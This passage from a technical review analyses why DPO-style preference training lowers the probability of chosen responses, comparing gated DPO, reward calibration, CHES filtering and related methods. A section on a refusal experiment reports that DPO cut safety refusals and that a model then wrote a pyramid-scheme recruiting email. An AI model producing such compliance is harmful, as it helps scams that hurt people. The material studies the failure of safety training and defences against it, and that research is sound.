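The ratio keeps rising as the margin grows. With $\beta = \lambda = 1$, it is 3 at the start and 6 at a margin of $\log 4$, both far above the bands in the example. Dividing the SFT term by the response's length makes the ratio much smaller. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a response of 100 tokens, it starts at only 1.2.

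The experiments fit this account. In the Reddit runs, DPO lowered the probability of both responses, while four objectives that explicitly favour the chosen log-probability (CPO, DPOP, SLiC-HF and a related ranking loss, RRHF) raised the probability of the chosen response. Chen and colleagues found that CPO often pushed the ratio to the upper edge of the band or past it, and the rejected response then became more likely too. An SFT term can therefore prevent displacement without suppressing the rejected response.

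### Losses that treat the two responses separately

Some losses give each response its own term, so that $d_w$ depends only on the chosen response's level and $d_l$ only on the rejected log-ratio. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which can also learn from single responses marked good or bad, is one of them. In the simplified form that Chen and colleagues analyse, its loss is

$$\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(-\rho_\theta(y_w)\big) + \lambda_l\,\sigma\big(\rho_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

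DIL-BCE has the same structure, with the logarithmic terms given earlier in place of the sigmoids.

Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO) gives the chosen response a constant weight of 1 and reduces the weight on the rejected response as that response becomes less probable. The next table shows these losses applied to Policies A and B from the medicine example, with $\beta$, $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ all equal to 1.

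| Loss | Value: reference | Value: Policy A | Value: Policy B | Ratio: reference | Ratio: Policy A | Ratio: Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KTO | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| DIL-BCE | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.42 | 1 | 1.5 | 37 |
| DDRO | 1.39 | 0.50 | 3.01 | 1 | 4.3 | 79 |

DIL-BCE has a loss of 0.83 under Policy A and 2.42 under Policy B, so the collapse scores much worse than not training at all. Neither term of the loss can be negative, so if the loss ends no higher than its starting value of $\log 4$, the chosen response must keep at least a third of its reference probability. As with BDPO, convexity extends the limit to the average level over a dataset, which cannot drop below $-\log 3$.

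KTO gives no such protection at these settings. Its loss at Policy B is below the starting value because the sigmoid caps the penalty for lowering the chosen response's probability at 1. Its push on the chosen response also weakens as that probability falls, from 0.25 at the reference to 0.08 at Policy B, while the corresponding push in DIL-BCE grows from 0.50 to 0.91. A larger $\lambda_w$ shifts KTO's balance toward the chosen response. Yuan and colleagues say no general prediction is possible because users tune $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ for each task.

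Separate terms do not remove the entanglement, because the drag on the chosen response still contains $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ whatever the loss. All three losses start with a ratio of 1, as DPO does, but they change how the ratio responds as training proceeds.

Suppose, for example, that we train only on the pair whose rejected score has length 1.5, and that the scores stay fixed. Under DIL-BCE, the chosen response loses about 3% of its probability before it starts to rise. The rise starts when the ratio reaches 1.2, by which point the rejected response has lost roughly a quarter of its probability. The ratio then settles near 1.57, well inside the band. In the same calculation, the ratio ends inside the band for any positive cosine below 1, although the scores in a real model would not stay fixed.

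Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in practice. When they trained Mistral-7B with DIL-BCE, the probability of the chosen responses often dipped at the start of a run and then stabilised, while that of the rejected responses kept falling. The ratio stayed near the centre of the band for most of the run.

DDRO's push on the chosen response, by contrast, never weakens. In the one-pair calculation, the ratio therefore rises until it reaches the upper edge of the band, where the rejected response's probability stops falling. Any disturbance can then push the ratio out of the band. This may help explain why DDRO left the band on Pythia-2.8B and did not keep the chosen response's probability stable while lowering the rejected response's, as intended. Giving each response its own loss is therefore not enough by itself.

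### A gate on improbable rejected responses

Another approach is to weaken the rejected update only where further suppression seems pointless. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, argue that the damage comes mainly from pushing down responses that are already very improbable. They multiply the rejected log-ratio by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big),$$

where $s$ summarises how probable the tokens of the rejected response are, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the gate closes. The optimiser treats $g$ as a constant. One version uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities for $s$, and the other uses their tenth percentile, which picks out the least probable tokens.

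The incentive ratio is $1/g$, so this is DPO-Shift with an $f$ that varies across pairs and during training. With the published settings for the geometric mean, $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$, the ratio is 1.4 when the mean token probability is 0.12, 2 when it is 0.10 and 13 when it is 0.05, and it can reach about 150. With the settings for the tenth percentile, $g$ never falls below 0.44, so the ratio cannot exceed 2.3.

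Because the gate reduces the rejected log-ratio's contribution to the number inside the sigmoid, the sigmoid also saturates later, and the chosen response keeps receiving a useful gradient for longer. Mouiche and Bahi confirmed that the gradient fades more slowly in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

The gate depends on the probability of the rejected response, not on the scores, so it can overshoot the band. When it closes far enough, the chosen response's update can start to raise the rejected response's probability. Mouiche and Bahi derive this effect and suggest that it explains why rejected responses gained probability in a few LLaMA-7B runs. The error is partly self-correcting, because the gate opens again as the rejected response becomes more probable.

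Their most detailed comparison used Pythia-410M and 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives changes in log-probability on held-out data relative to the model before preference training.

| Method | Chosen | Unrelated responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | +14.81 |
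| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | +8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | +7.77 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |
| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | +1.30 | −3.86 | +8.90 |

Gating turned a large fall in the probability of the chosen responses into a small rise, and their probability also rose with gating in the other seven combinations of model and dataset. Gating helped most where plain DPO had lowered that probability most. With LLaMA-7B on Anthropic-HH, the fall under plain DPO was only 0.06, so there was little to reverse.

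The two-response equations omit unrelated responses. Their column shows that DPO lowered their probability even more than that of the chosen responses. Meanwhile, the model's single most likely output gained 5.85 log units. Gating prevented most of this concentration of probability.

DPO-Shift barely reduced displacement in this comparison, despite its large effect on perplexity in the Llama and Qwen experiments, so a global multiplier evidently needs retuning for each setting. Cal-DPO has no gate but achieved almost the same result as gating. It adds squared terms that pull both log-ratios toward fixed targets, which makes it an explicit constraint. The experiment therefore shows that reweighting can match a constraint on this measure, but not that it is better.

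There is little evidence yet on the quality of the gated models' answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the ungated versions in every comparison, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%, but the test used only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi leave human judgements and standard benchmarks to future work.

### Reward calibration

A more direct method is to measure the scores and set the ratio from them. Yuan and colleagues had already suggested $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, which satisfies both conditions whenever the cosine is below 1. Chen and colleagues show that this value is the centre of the band on a logarithmic scale, so it leaves the most room for random fluctuations in either direction.

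Reward calibration multiplies the chosen gradient by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and the rejected gradient by its inverse, where $r^*$ is the target ratio and $r$ is the loss's current one. For DPO and the pair with a rejected score of length 1.5, these factors are 1.22 and 0.82. The chosen response's rate changes from −0.20 to +0.24, the rejected one's from −1.05 to −0.37, and the margin's from 0.85 to 0.61. Like DPO-Shift, calibration slows the margin's growth, but it adjusts the ratio automatically.

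Calculating full scores for every pair would take a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues use only the parameters nearest the output. On Mistral-7B, this gave a band close to the one from all trainable parameters. They smooth the measurements over successive batches and use the current cosine to limit the correction. The extra work added about 3% to average training time for Mistral-7B and 18% for Pythia-410M, where they updated every parameter.

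The amount of smoothing hardly affected the average benchmark score. In DPO runs on Pythia-2.8B, the score stayed between 28.4 and 29.0 as the weight on past measurements varied from 0.5 to 0.999. At 0.999 the smoothed correction changes very slowly, so a well-chosen constant ratio might have worked almost as well for that model and dataset. A test against DPO-Shift with a tuned $f$ would show whether that is true.

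Calibration changed the likelihoods as intended in many runs. Under plain DPO, the ratio often dipped below the band and both responses lost probability. With calibration, the ratio stayed inside the band for more of training, and the chosen responses more often kept or gained probability while the rejected ones lost it.

The benchmark results are harder to interpret. The next table gives average scores after one epoch of training on UltraFeedback. The averages cover six tests of knowledge and reasoning for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four for Pythia-2.8B.

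| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B, DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Mistral-7B, DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DIL-BCE | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 26.91 | 28.77 |
| Pythia-2.8B, DDRO | 29.63 | 28.28 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B is less impressive than it looks because the uncalibrated model had collapsed on several tests. It scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, and 11.7% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten, so both scores are close to guessing. The uncalibrated DDRO model had exactly the same scores on ARC, MMLU-Pro and a third test, BBH, which suggests that both models were giving meaningless answers on those tests. However, the uncalibrated DPO model still solved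 37.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, about as many as the models that hadn't collapsed.

After a second epoch, uncalibrated DPO averaged 36.84 and calibrated DPO 36.93. A gradual loss of probability on chosen responses would not normally disappear with more of the same training. A broken run or faulty evaluation seems at least as likely to have caused uncalibrated DPO's low score after one epoch. The baseline, apparently the model before preference training, scored 36.13, so calibrated DPO improved on it by only 0.31 after one epoch.

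Calibration made little difference when the uncalibrated run had already gone well. DPO's gain of 0.48 on Qwen2.5-7B is small compared with the standard errors, which were about three points on two of the six tests. SimPO and DIL-BCE scores barely changed on Mistral-7B.

The strongest support for calibration comes from Pythia-2.8B, where DPO, SimPO and IPO each gained about two points. The result hardest to reconcile with the theory comes from the same model. Uncalibrated DDRO had left the band, yet it achieved the highest average of the eighteen runs reported for that model, and calibration lowered its score by 1.35 points. A model can evidently do well on these tests without staying in the band.

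Most of the tests measure knowledge and reasoning, which preference training on chat data may not affect much. On AlpacaEval 2, calibrated DPO on Pythia-2.8B won 70.6% of comparisons with its baseline, while calibrated DIL-BCE won 51.4%. These win rates are better evidence than the test scores that calibration improves DPO's answers, and they fit the prediction that a loss already inside the band should gain less. However, both come from one small model, and an automatic judge chose the winners.

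### Beyond a single pair

The band describes one pair at one moment, but real training updates many pairs together. Chen and colleagues used batches of 32. For pair $i$ in a batch of $n$, the chosen response's rate of change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(d_w^{\,j}\,\langle s_w^{\,i},s_w^{\,j}\rangle - d_l^{\,j}\,\langle s_w^{\,i},s_l^{\,j}\rangle\Big).$$

The derivation of the band includes only the term with $j = i$. If the scores of the other 31 rejected responses partly align with that of this chosen response, their updates can together lower its probability more than its own update raises it, even when its own ratio is ideal. Updates from later batches can also lower its probability, long after the model last saw the pair.

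The optimiser also changes the step. The calibration experiments used AdamW, which carries momentum from earlier gradients and scales each parameter separately. Momentum can keep lowering a chosen response's probability even after the current gradient would raise it. The separate scaling changes the relative weight of different directions, so a cosine computed from the raw scores may not match the coupling in the actual update. The equations are also first-order, so they become less accurate as steps get larger.

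Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their equations predict the signs of local changes rather than whole trajectories. In one of their Mistral-7B runs, calibrated CPO stayed largely inside the band, yet the probabilities of both responses still fell together for short periods. They attribute this to the local nature of the condition, and the omitted terms could produce the same pattern. DIL-BCE's guarantee avoids this weakness because it depends on the final value of the loss rather than the training path. However, it allows a larger fall, down to a third of the reference probability in a typical case.

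## The case that the data and the model's geometry decide

When a pair's two scores are nearly parallel, no incentive ratio helps much. Razin and colleagues argue that scores align this way when the model represents the two responses similarly, and that this similarity drives displacement. If so, applying a new outer function to the margin does not remove the cause, and developers would do better to choose different pairs.

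### What the outer function can change

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a hidden state $h$, a long list of numbers. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $W_z$ of the same length. The inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$ is the token's logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

The main theorem covers losses of the form $\ell(\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))$, where $\ell$ is convex and decreasing near the starting point. DPO, IPO, and SLiC without its likelihood term have this form. So do REBEL, which fits the margin to a difference in reward, and GPO, a family that replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with other convex functions.

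All of these losses give the two scores the same weight, $-\ell'$, where $\ell'$ is the slope of $\ell$. On a single pair, the outer function therefore affects the speed of the update but not its direction, $s_w-s_l$. With small enough steps, all of the losses move the model along the same path, so they give the same level at a given margin. They differ only in how fast the model moves and where it stops. With many pairs, the outer function also determines which pairs count most, so the paths can diverge.

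In analyzing the scores, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden state of every piece of text as a parameter that training can adjust freely. In a real network, hidden states depend on shared weights, so changing one changes others. The theorem also describes only the rate of change at one moment, so it doesn't predict a whole training run.

### How probability can move to the opposite answer

Suppose each response is a single token. Up to the factor $-\ell'$, the chosen token's log-probability then changes at the rate

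$$\langle W_w-\bar W,\; W_w-W_l\rangle + (1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,\|h\|^2, \qquad \bar W=\sum_z\pi(z)\,W_z .$$

The first term comes from the hidden state, which moves in the direction $W_w-W_l$. The second term comes from the unembeddings and is never negative. So if the hidden state stays fixed, the chosen token cannot lose probability under any of these losses.

In a small version of the medicine example, each answer is a single token whose unembedding has two invented coordinates, one for caution and one for emphasis. Fixed logit offsets set the starting probabilities, and only the hidden state changes.

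| Answer | Caution | Emphasis | Starting probability | Rate of change of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: "No, do not combine them" | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.4 |
| Rejected: "No, never" | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | −1.4 |
| Same advice in other words | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.4 |
| Opposite advice: "Yes, that is fine" | −1 | −1 | 0.30 | +1.6 |

The chosen and rejected answers are equally cautious, so caution cancels from the difference between them. Training therefore pushes only toward less emphasis, which favors the mildest available answer, "Yes, that is fine". The margin grows at a rate of 1 while probability moves to the opposite advice, as in Run C. If the opposite answer were "Yes, absolutely", with an emphasis of 2, the chosen answer would gain at a rate of 0.5. Whether the chosen answer gains or loses probability therefore depends on answers that are not in the loss.

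Razin and colleagues checked one element of this explanation in three real models. They split the difference between the chosen and rejected unembeddings into a part parallel to the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six combinations of model and token pair, although only slightly for one of them. For "No" and "Never" in OLMo-1B, the perpendicular part had length 2.26 and the parallel part 1.62. But these lengths do not predict how far the chosen token's probability fell. Gemma-2B had the most lopsided split, 3.14 against 0.16, and one of the smallest falls.

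### Training on one prompt

The experiments used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model would say it. Razin and colleagues first ran SFT on one-word answers, then trained each model with DPO on a single random prompt for 100 steps. They repeated this with ten prompts per setting and kept only runs in which the loss fell at every step, to rule out instability. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

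| Model | Chosen over rejected | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.89 to 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.88 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.07 to 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | 0.99 to 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.91 to 0.66 |

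Chosen responses also lost much of their probability without the round of SFT. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10. Such falls therefore don't require prior SFT, which *From r to Q* had suggested as the cause, or interference among many training examples.

These drops are measured from a high point during training to a later low point. In four of the six DPO settings, the chosen token was still more probable after 100 steps than before training. With Gemma-2B and "No" preferred over "Never", its probability had risen by 0.84. Those four settings would not count as displacement under the definition that compares the model before and after training.

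The shift to the opposite meaning was also temporary in the best-known case. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens with the largest gains in any run, and the token for "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. At step 100, nearly all the gain went to two versions of "no" with a leading space. Displacement changed from catastrophic to benign during these runs, so the result also depends on when training stops.

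IPO went through the same sequence more slowly. "Yes" had gained 0.50 by step 25, and the spaced "no" had gained 0.94 by step 100, as expected if the two losses follow one path at different speeds. In the other settings, the chosen response lost less probability under IPO than under DPO, but this is not evidence that the shape of IPO's loss protects it, because IPO's learning rate was a tenth of DPO's.

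### The CHES score

For responses of several tokens, the rate also depends on inner products between hidden states along the chosen response and hidden states along the rejected one. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, determined by the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, and set them all to one. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

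$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w=\sum_k h_{x,\,y_w^{<k}},\quad H_l=\sum_k h_{x,\,y_l^{<k}} .$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_w^{<k}}$ is the hidden state after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response, so $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts that response. A high score means that the rejected response's sum points in a similar direction to $H_w$ and is long relative to it.

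Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The quantity $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_w\|^2$ is positive when a DPO step lowers the chosen response's probability. The CHES score replaces these gradients with summed hidden states, so it needs only one forward pass through the data.

To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model, the higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost. Chosen responses in the lowest-scoring groups gained probability. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed in *Smaug*, did not predict displacement, and neither did the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states.

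Response length complicates this result. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. If all hidden states pointed the same way and had norm one, the score for a chosen response of $n_w$ tokens and a rejected one of $n_l$ would be $n_w(n_l-n_w)$, which is high whenever the rejected response is longer. High-scoring pairs did tend to have longer rejected responses. The test didn't compare the score with the difference in length as a predictor, so it is unclear how much the hidden states add. A length-normalised version of the score, which compares average hidden states instead of sums, avoids this bias.

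Training on other examples can also lower the probability of a chosen answer. Suppose a second prompt has its own pair of single-token answers, neither of which is the first prompt's chosen answer. Training on the second pair usually lowers the probability of the first prompt's chosen answer if the model, given the first prompt, already assigns a higher probability to the second pair's chosen token than to its rejected one. This effect is one of the cross terms that both the band of safe ratios and a score computed separately for each pair omit.

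### Training a model to refuse

The refusal experiment tests whether displacement harms a model in practice. Razin and colleagues used about 435 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and trained on 85% of them. For each request, Gemma-2B-IT or Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred response when both or neither were refusals. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of cases both responses were refusals.

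One epoch of DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the held-out requests. After training, Llama wrote an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, although both of its original responses to that request were refusals. Nothing in the training data rewarded complying over refusing, so a trade-off with helpfulness does not explain the drop in refusals.

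The learning rate was the highest that still reduced the loss by the end of training. The results therefore show what DPO can do when trained on such pairs at a high learning rate, and a lower rate might do less damage.

Razin and colleagues then compared three remedies. The first adds an SFT term, with a coefficient chosen from three values to maximise refusals. The second keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The third replaces the pairs with "gold" ones, each made of a refusal and a non-refusal that human raters had labelled. The table shows how the average log-probability of the chosen responses changed.

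| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| IPO | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| IPO with SFT term | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| IPO on filtered pairs | −45.9 | −29.2 |

All three remedies prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. But the chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability after filtering, and most of it must have gone to other refusals. The SFT term made the chosen responses more probable, and the gold pairs also stopped them from losing probability. A developer who monitored only the chosen log-probabilities would therefore have picked the SFT term over filtering and ended up with a model that refused less often than the filtered one.

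Filtering also reduced the amount of training. Five percent of about 370 pairs is 18 pairs, which would be one update per epoch at the stated batch size of 32, compared with about twelve for the full data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked just as well, but refusals fell when more pairs were kept. No run trained on a random 5% of the pairs, so part of the benefit may come from training less. Stopping early cannot explain all of it, because the refusal rate rose above its starting value.

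The gold pairs are better evidence that distinct responses help, since using them didn't require removing any data, although training on them used a learning rate one-fifth as high. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell both times, so the damage does not come only from pushing down the probability of refusals.

### The squeezing effect

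*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers another explanation for why long DPO runs on responses the model did not generate make even the chosen responses less likely. In what the paper calls the squeezing effect, lowering the probability of an already improbable response moves probability mainly to the model's most likely output.

The softmax function produces the effect because a step that lowers the rejected token's log-probability raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these tokens gets the largest increase, and the others can lose probability even though their logits rise. The table shows the rates of change for four single-token answers with a fixed hidden state of length one.

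| Answer | Probability | Lowering the rejected answer only | DPO's two updates together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 0.60 | +0.16 | −0.09 |
| Another answer | 0.29 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Chosen | 0.10 | −0.34 | +0.91 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −1.43 | −1.09 |

If the rejected answer were likely, the same push could raise the chosen answer's probability. For example, if the rejected answer has probability 0.50, the chosen one 0.10, and two others 0.30 and 0.10, pushing the rejected answer down raises the other three. So the squeeze is worst when the model would hardly ever produce the rejected response, which is more often the case in data from other sources than in the model's own samples.

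The last column of the table shows why Razin and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. When DPO also raises the chosen answer, the parts of the two updates that depend on the other tokens cancel, and the squeeze disappears. They prove that the chosen answer never loses probability in this setting, the one Ren and Sutherland analyse. Displacement therefore requires something more, such as a changing hidden state. In longer responses, the cancellation also becomes inexact after the first token that differs, because the chosen and rejected tokens then follow different text.

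In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also warn that extending the single-update analysis to all of DPO "can be misleading". They took the fully trained model's answers to held-out prompts and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the DPO update moved the model toward those answers. If squeezing drove the outcome, much of that movement should come from the half that lowers the probability of rejected responses.

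When Pythia-2.8B was trained on UltraFeedback, lowering rejected responses had no clear squeezing effect on prompts from the same dataset, and raising chosen responses accounted for most of the change. On prompts from a different helpfulness dataset, lowering rejected responses first moved the model away from its final answers and later moved it toward them. Qwen3-1.7B also showed the later effect. These results are compatible with squeezing late in training on unfamiliar prompts, but they count against squeezing as a general account of DPO.

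Some measurements match the pattern. Mouiche and Bahi, for example, found that the probability of the model's single most likely output rose under DPO. Neither a reshaped pair loss nor an SFT term evaluates that output unless it is in the pair.

The squeezing account doesn't necessarily favour changing the data over changing the loss. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images and text, traces the instability to rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. DPO's weighting often fails to shrink their gradients enough, and the paper concludes that this unregulated part of the update causes the instability, rather than preference optimisation itself. If so, a gate that limits updates from improbable rejected responses is a sensible fix.

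### Better chosen responses and fresh rejected ones

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, study which half of the pair matters more. If the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

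With $\beta=1$ and rejected responses drawn from the reference policy, the best policy is $\pi_w$. The average level of the chosen responses is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which cannot be negative. So for some data, plain DPO has no displacement at its optimum. This assumes that the data cover every response, which ordinary preference data do not.

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of either the chosen or the rejected responses while holding the other fixed. Better chosen responses consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Better chosen responses also helped when the quality gap between the two stayed the same. These experiments measured the quality of the trained model and don't show whether the chosen responses kept their probability. Still, they suggest that a loss can weaken the rejected update, as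 BDPO and gating do, without making the model much worse.

Their analysis of a simplified online setting bears more directly on displacement. In this setting, the chosen responses are good and fixed, and the current model generates new rejected responses throughout training. Pan and colleagues show that DPO then essentially reduces to SFT on the chosen responses. A model's scores average to zero over its own samples, so if the weight on each pair is about the same, the drag $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ averages out and only the upward push on the chosen response remains. Developers can thus get much of the effect of an SFT term by changing where the rejected responses come from, but this requires generating text during training.

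One theorem states that a DPO step does not change the probability of a response that is absent from the data, which is hard to reconcile with displacement. In the OLMo-1B runs, "no" with a leading space was neither the chosen nor the rejected response, yet its probability rose by 0.90. The theorem cannot hold for a network whose responses share parameters, although DPO does lack any signal to favour a good response that the data omit.

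### Learning from ambiguous pairs

Filtering discards information. Two refusals may differ in tone or usefulness, and someone training a chat model may care about those differences. They mattered little in the refusal experiment, where the only aim was to make the model refuse. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering improves general instruction following.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* and propose a way to keep the difficult pairs. Their method, ComPO, applies ordinary direct alignment to clear pairs. For ambiguous pairs, it makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines many of these one-bit results into a single update direction, without computing the gradient of a preference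 loss on those pairs.

ComPO thus searches by trial and error for the kind of direction that reward calibration computes from the scores. The practical version of ComPO changes only the output layer. Razin and colleagues prove that, under this restriction and with single-token responses, even DPO can't lower the chosen response's probability. Part of ComPO's protection against that drop may therefore come from leaving the hidden states unchanged. Running DPO on the same pairs while training only the output layer would test this.

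Chen, Chen and colleagues report higher win rates than existing direct methods, including length-adjusted win rates, on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They say only that their measurements of individual pairs are consistent with less displacement. Their definition of ambiguity also differs from the one behind CHES. They select pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model, but "Yes" and "No" can be equally likely despite having opposite meanings.

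### Losses outside the theorem

The theorem covers only losses that are functions of the margin, so it supports only for those losses the claim that geometry determines whether chosen responses lose probability. It excludes SquaredPO and every other f-DPO loss except DPO, as well as BDPO and DIL-BCE. Razin and colleagues list KTO among the methods that still need study.

The analysis does extend to two modifications. Adding an SFT term with coefficient $\lambda$ adds $\lambda\|s_w\|^2$ to the chosen response's rate of change. Giving the chosen log-probability a larger weight than the rejected one inside the loss adds a positive multiple of $\|s_w\|^2$. Both modifications push the chosen response's probability up, but the analysis doesn't show that either the SFT constraint or the reweighted loss pushes hard enough to keep it from falling, since the original term may be more negative.

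In the example with caution and emphasis, reweighting alone stops the chosen answer from falling once its update has 1.77 times the weight of the rejected answer's. At a ratio of 2, the chosen answer's rate changes from −0.4 to +0.12, and the rate of "Yes, that is fine" drops from +1.6 to +0.12. The margin still grows, at 0.6 instead of 1. The geometry is the same in both cases, so it determines the outcome only for a given choice of weights. For pairs with nearly parallel scores, though, it is better to change the pair.

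No one has tested whether reweighting would preserve refusals in a real model. The refusal experiment compared DPO and IPO, with and without an SFT term, but included no loss that weights the chosen and rejected responses unequally.

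## The case that a falling chosen likelihood often does no harm

Extra loss terms, reshaped losses and filtered data are worth the trouble only if the fall in chosen probability does harm. *From r to Q* gives a reason to expect some fall even when training goes well, and in later experiments models often answered best after the chosen responses had become somewhat less probable. But the refusal experiment shows that a fall can also be dangerous.

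### Why some decline is normal

The argument in *From r to Q* starts from an identity. If we average the log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference policy, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so this average is below zero whenever the model differs from the reference. In the four-answer medicine example it is −0.11 in Run A, where the chosen answer doubled in probability, and −0.36 in Runs B and C.

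The chosen answer gained probability in Run A, so the identity alone does not imply that chosen responses must lose it. The argument also requires SFT on the chosen responses, which trains the reference policy to imitate them. If this succeeds, the chosen responses look like ordinary samples from the reference, and their average level is also minus the KL divergence.

We can see how much depends on this premise by writing $p_w$ for the distribution that the chosen responses come from. Their average level is then exactly

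$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\big[\rho_\theta(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The first term measures how badly the reference model imitates the chosen responses, and the second measures how badly the trained model does. Perfect SFT makes the first term zero, so the level can only fall. Without SFT, the first term is positive, so the chosen responses can gain probability. This is consistent with the run without SFT in *From r to Q*, where their average level stayed above zero.

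Models that generate their own preference pairs have little room even without SFT. If a model writes two responses and a rater picks one, no response can be more than twice as common among the winners as among the model's samples. The first term is therefore at most $\log 2$, and on new prompts the average level cannot rise above 0.69. (On the training pairs it can go higher, because the model can memorise them.)

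Even a large fall in likelihood doesn't necessarily mean that training has done harm. The best policy for the RLHF objective changes each response's log-probability, relative to the reference model, by $r/\beta - \log Z$. If the rewards of responses sampled from the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the average change is $-s^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $s=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is a fall of 50 nats, or a quarter of a nat per token in a 200-token response.

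However, the identity holds for every policy that has moved, whether toward good answers or bad ones, and Runs B and C have the same average. The models in the refusal experiment generated their own pairs, so by this argument their chosen refusals would have little room to gain and would probably lose probability. They did, and the models then complied with many more unsafe requests, so a fall can do serious harm even when it is expected.

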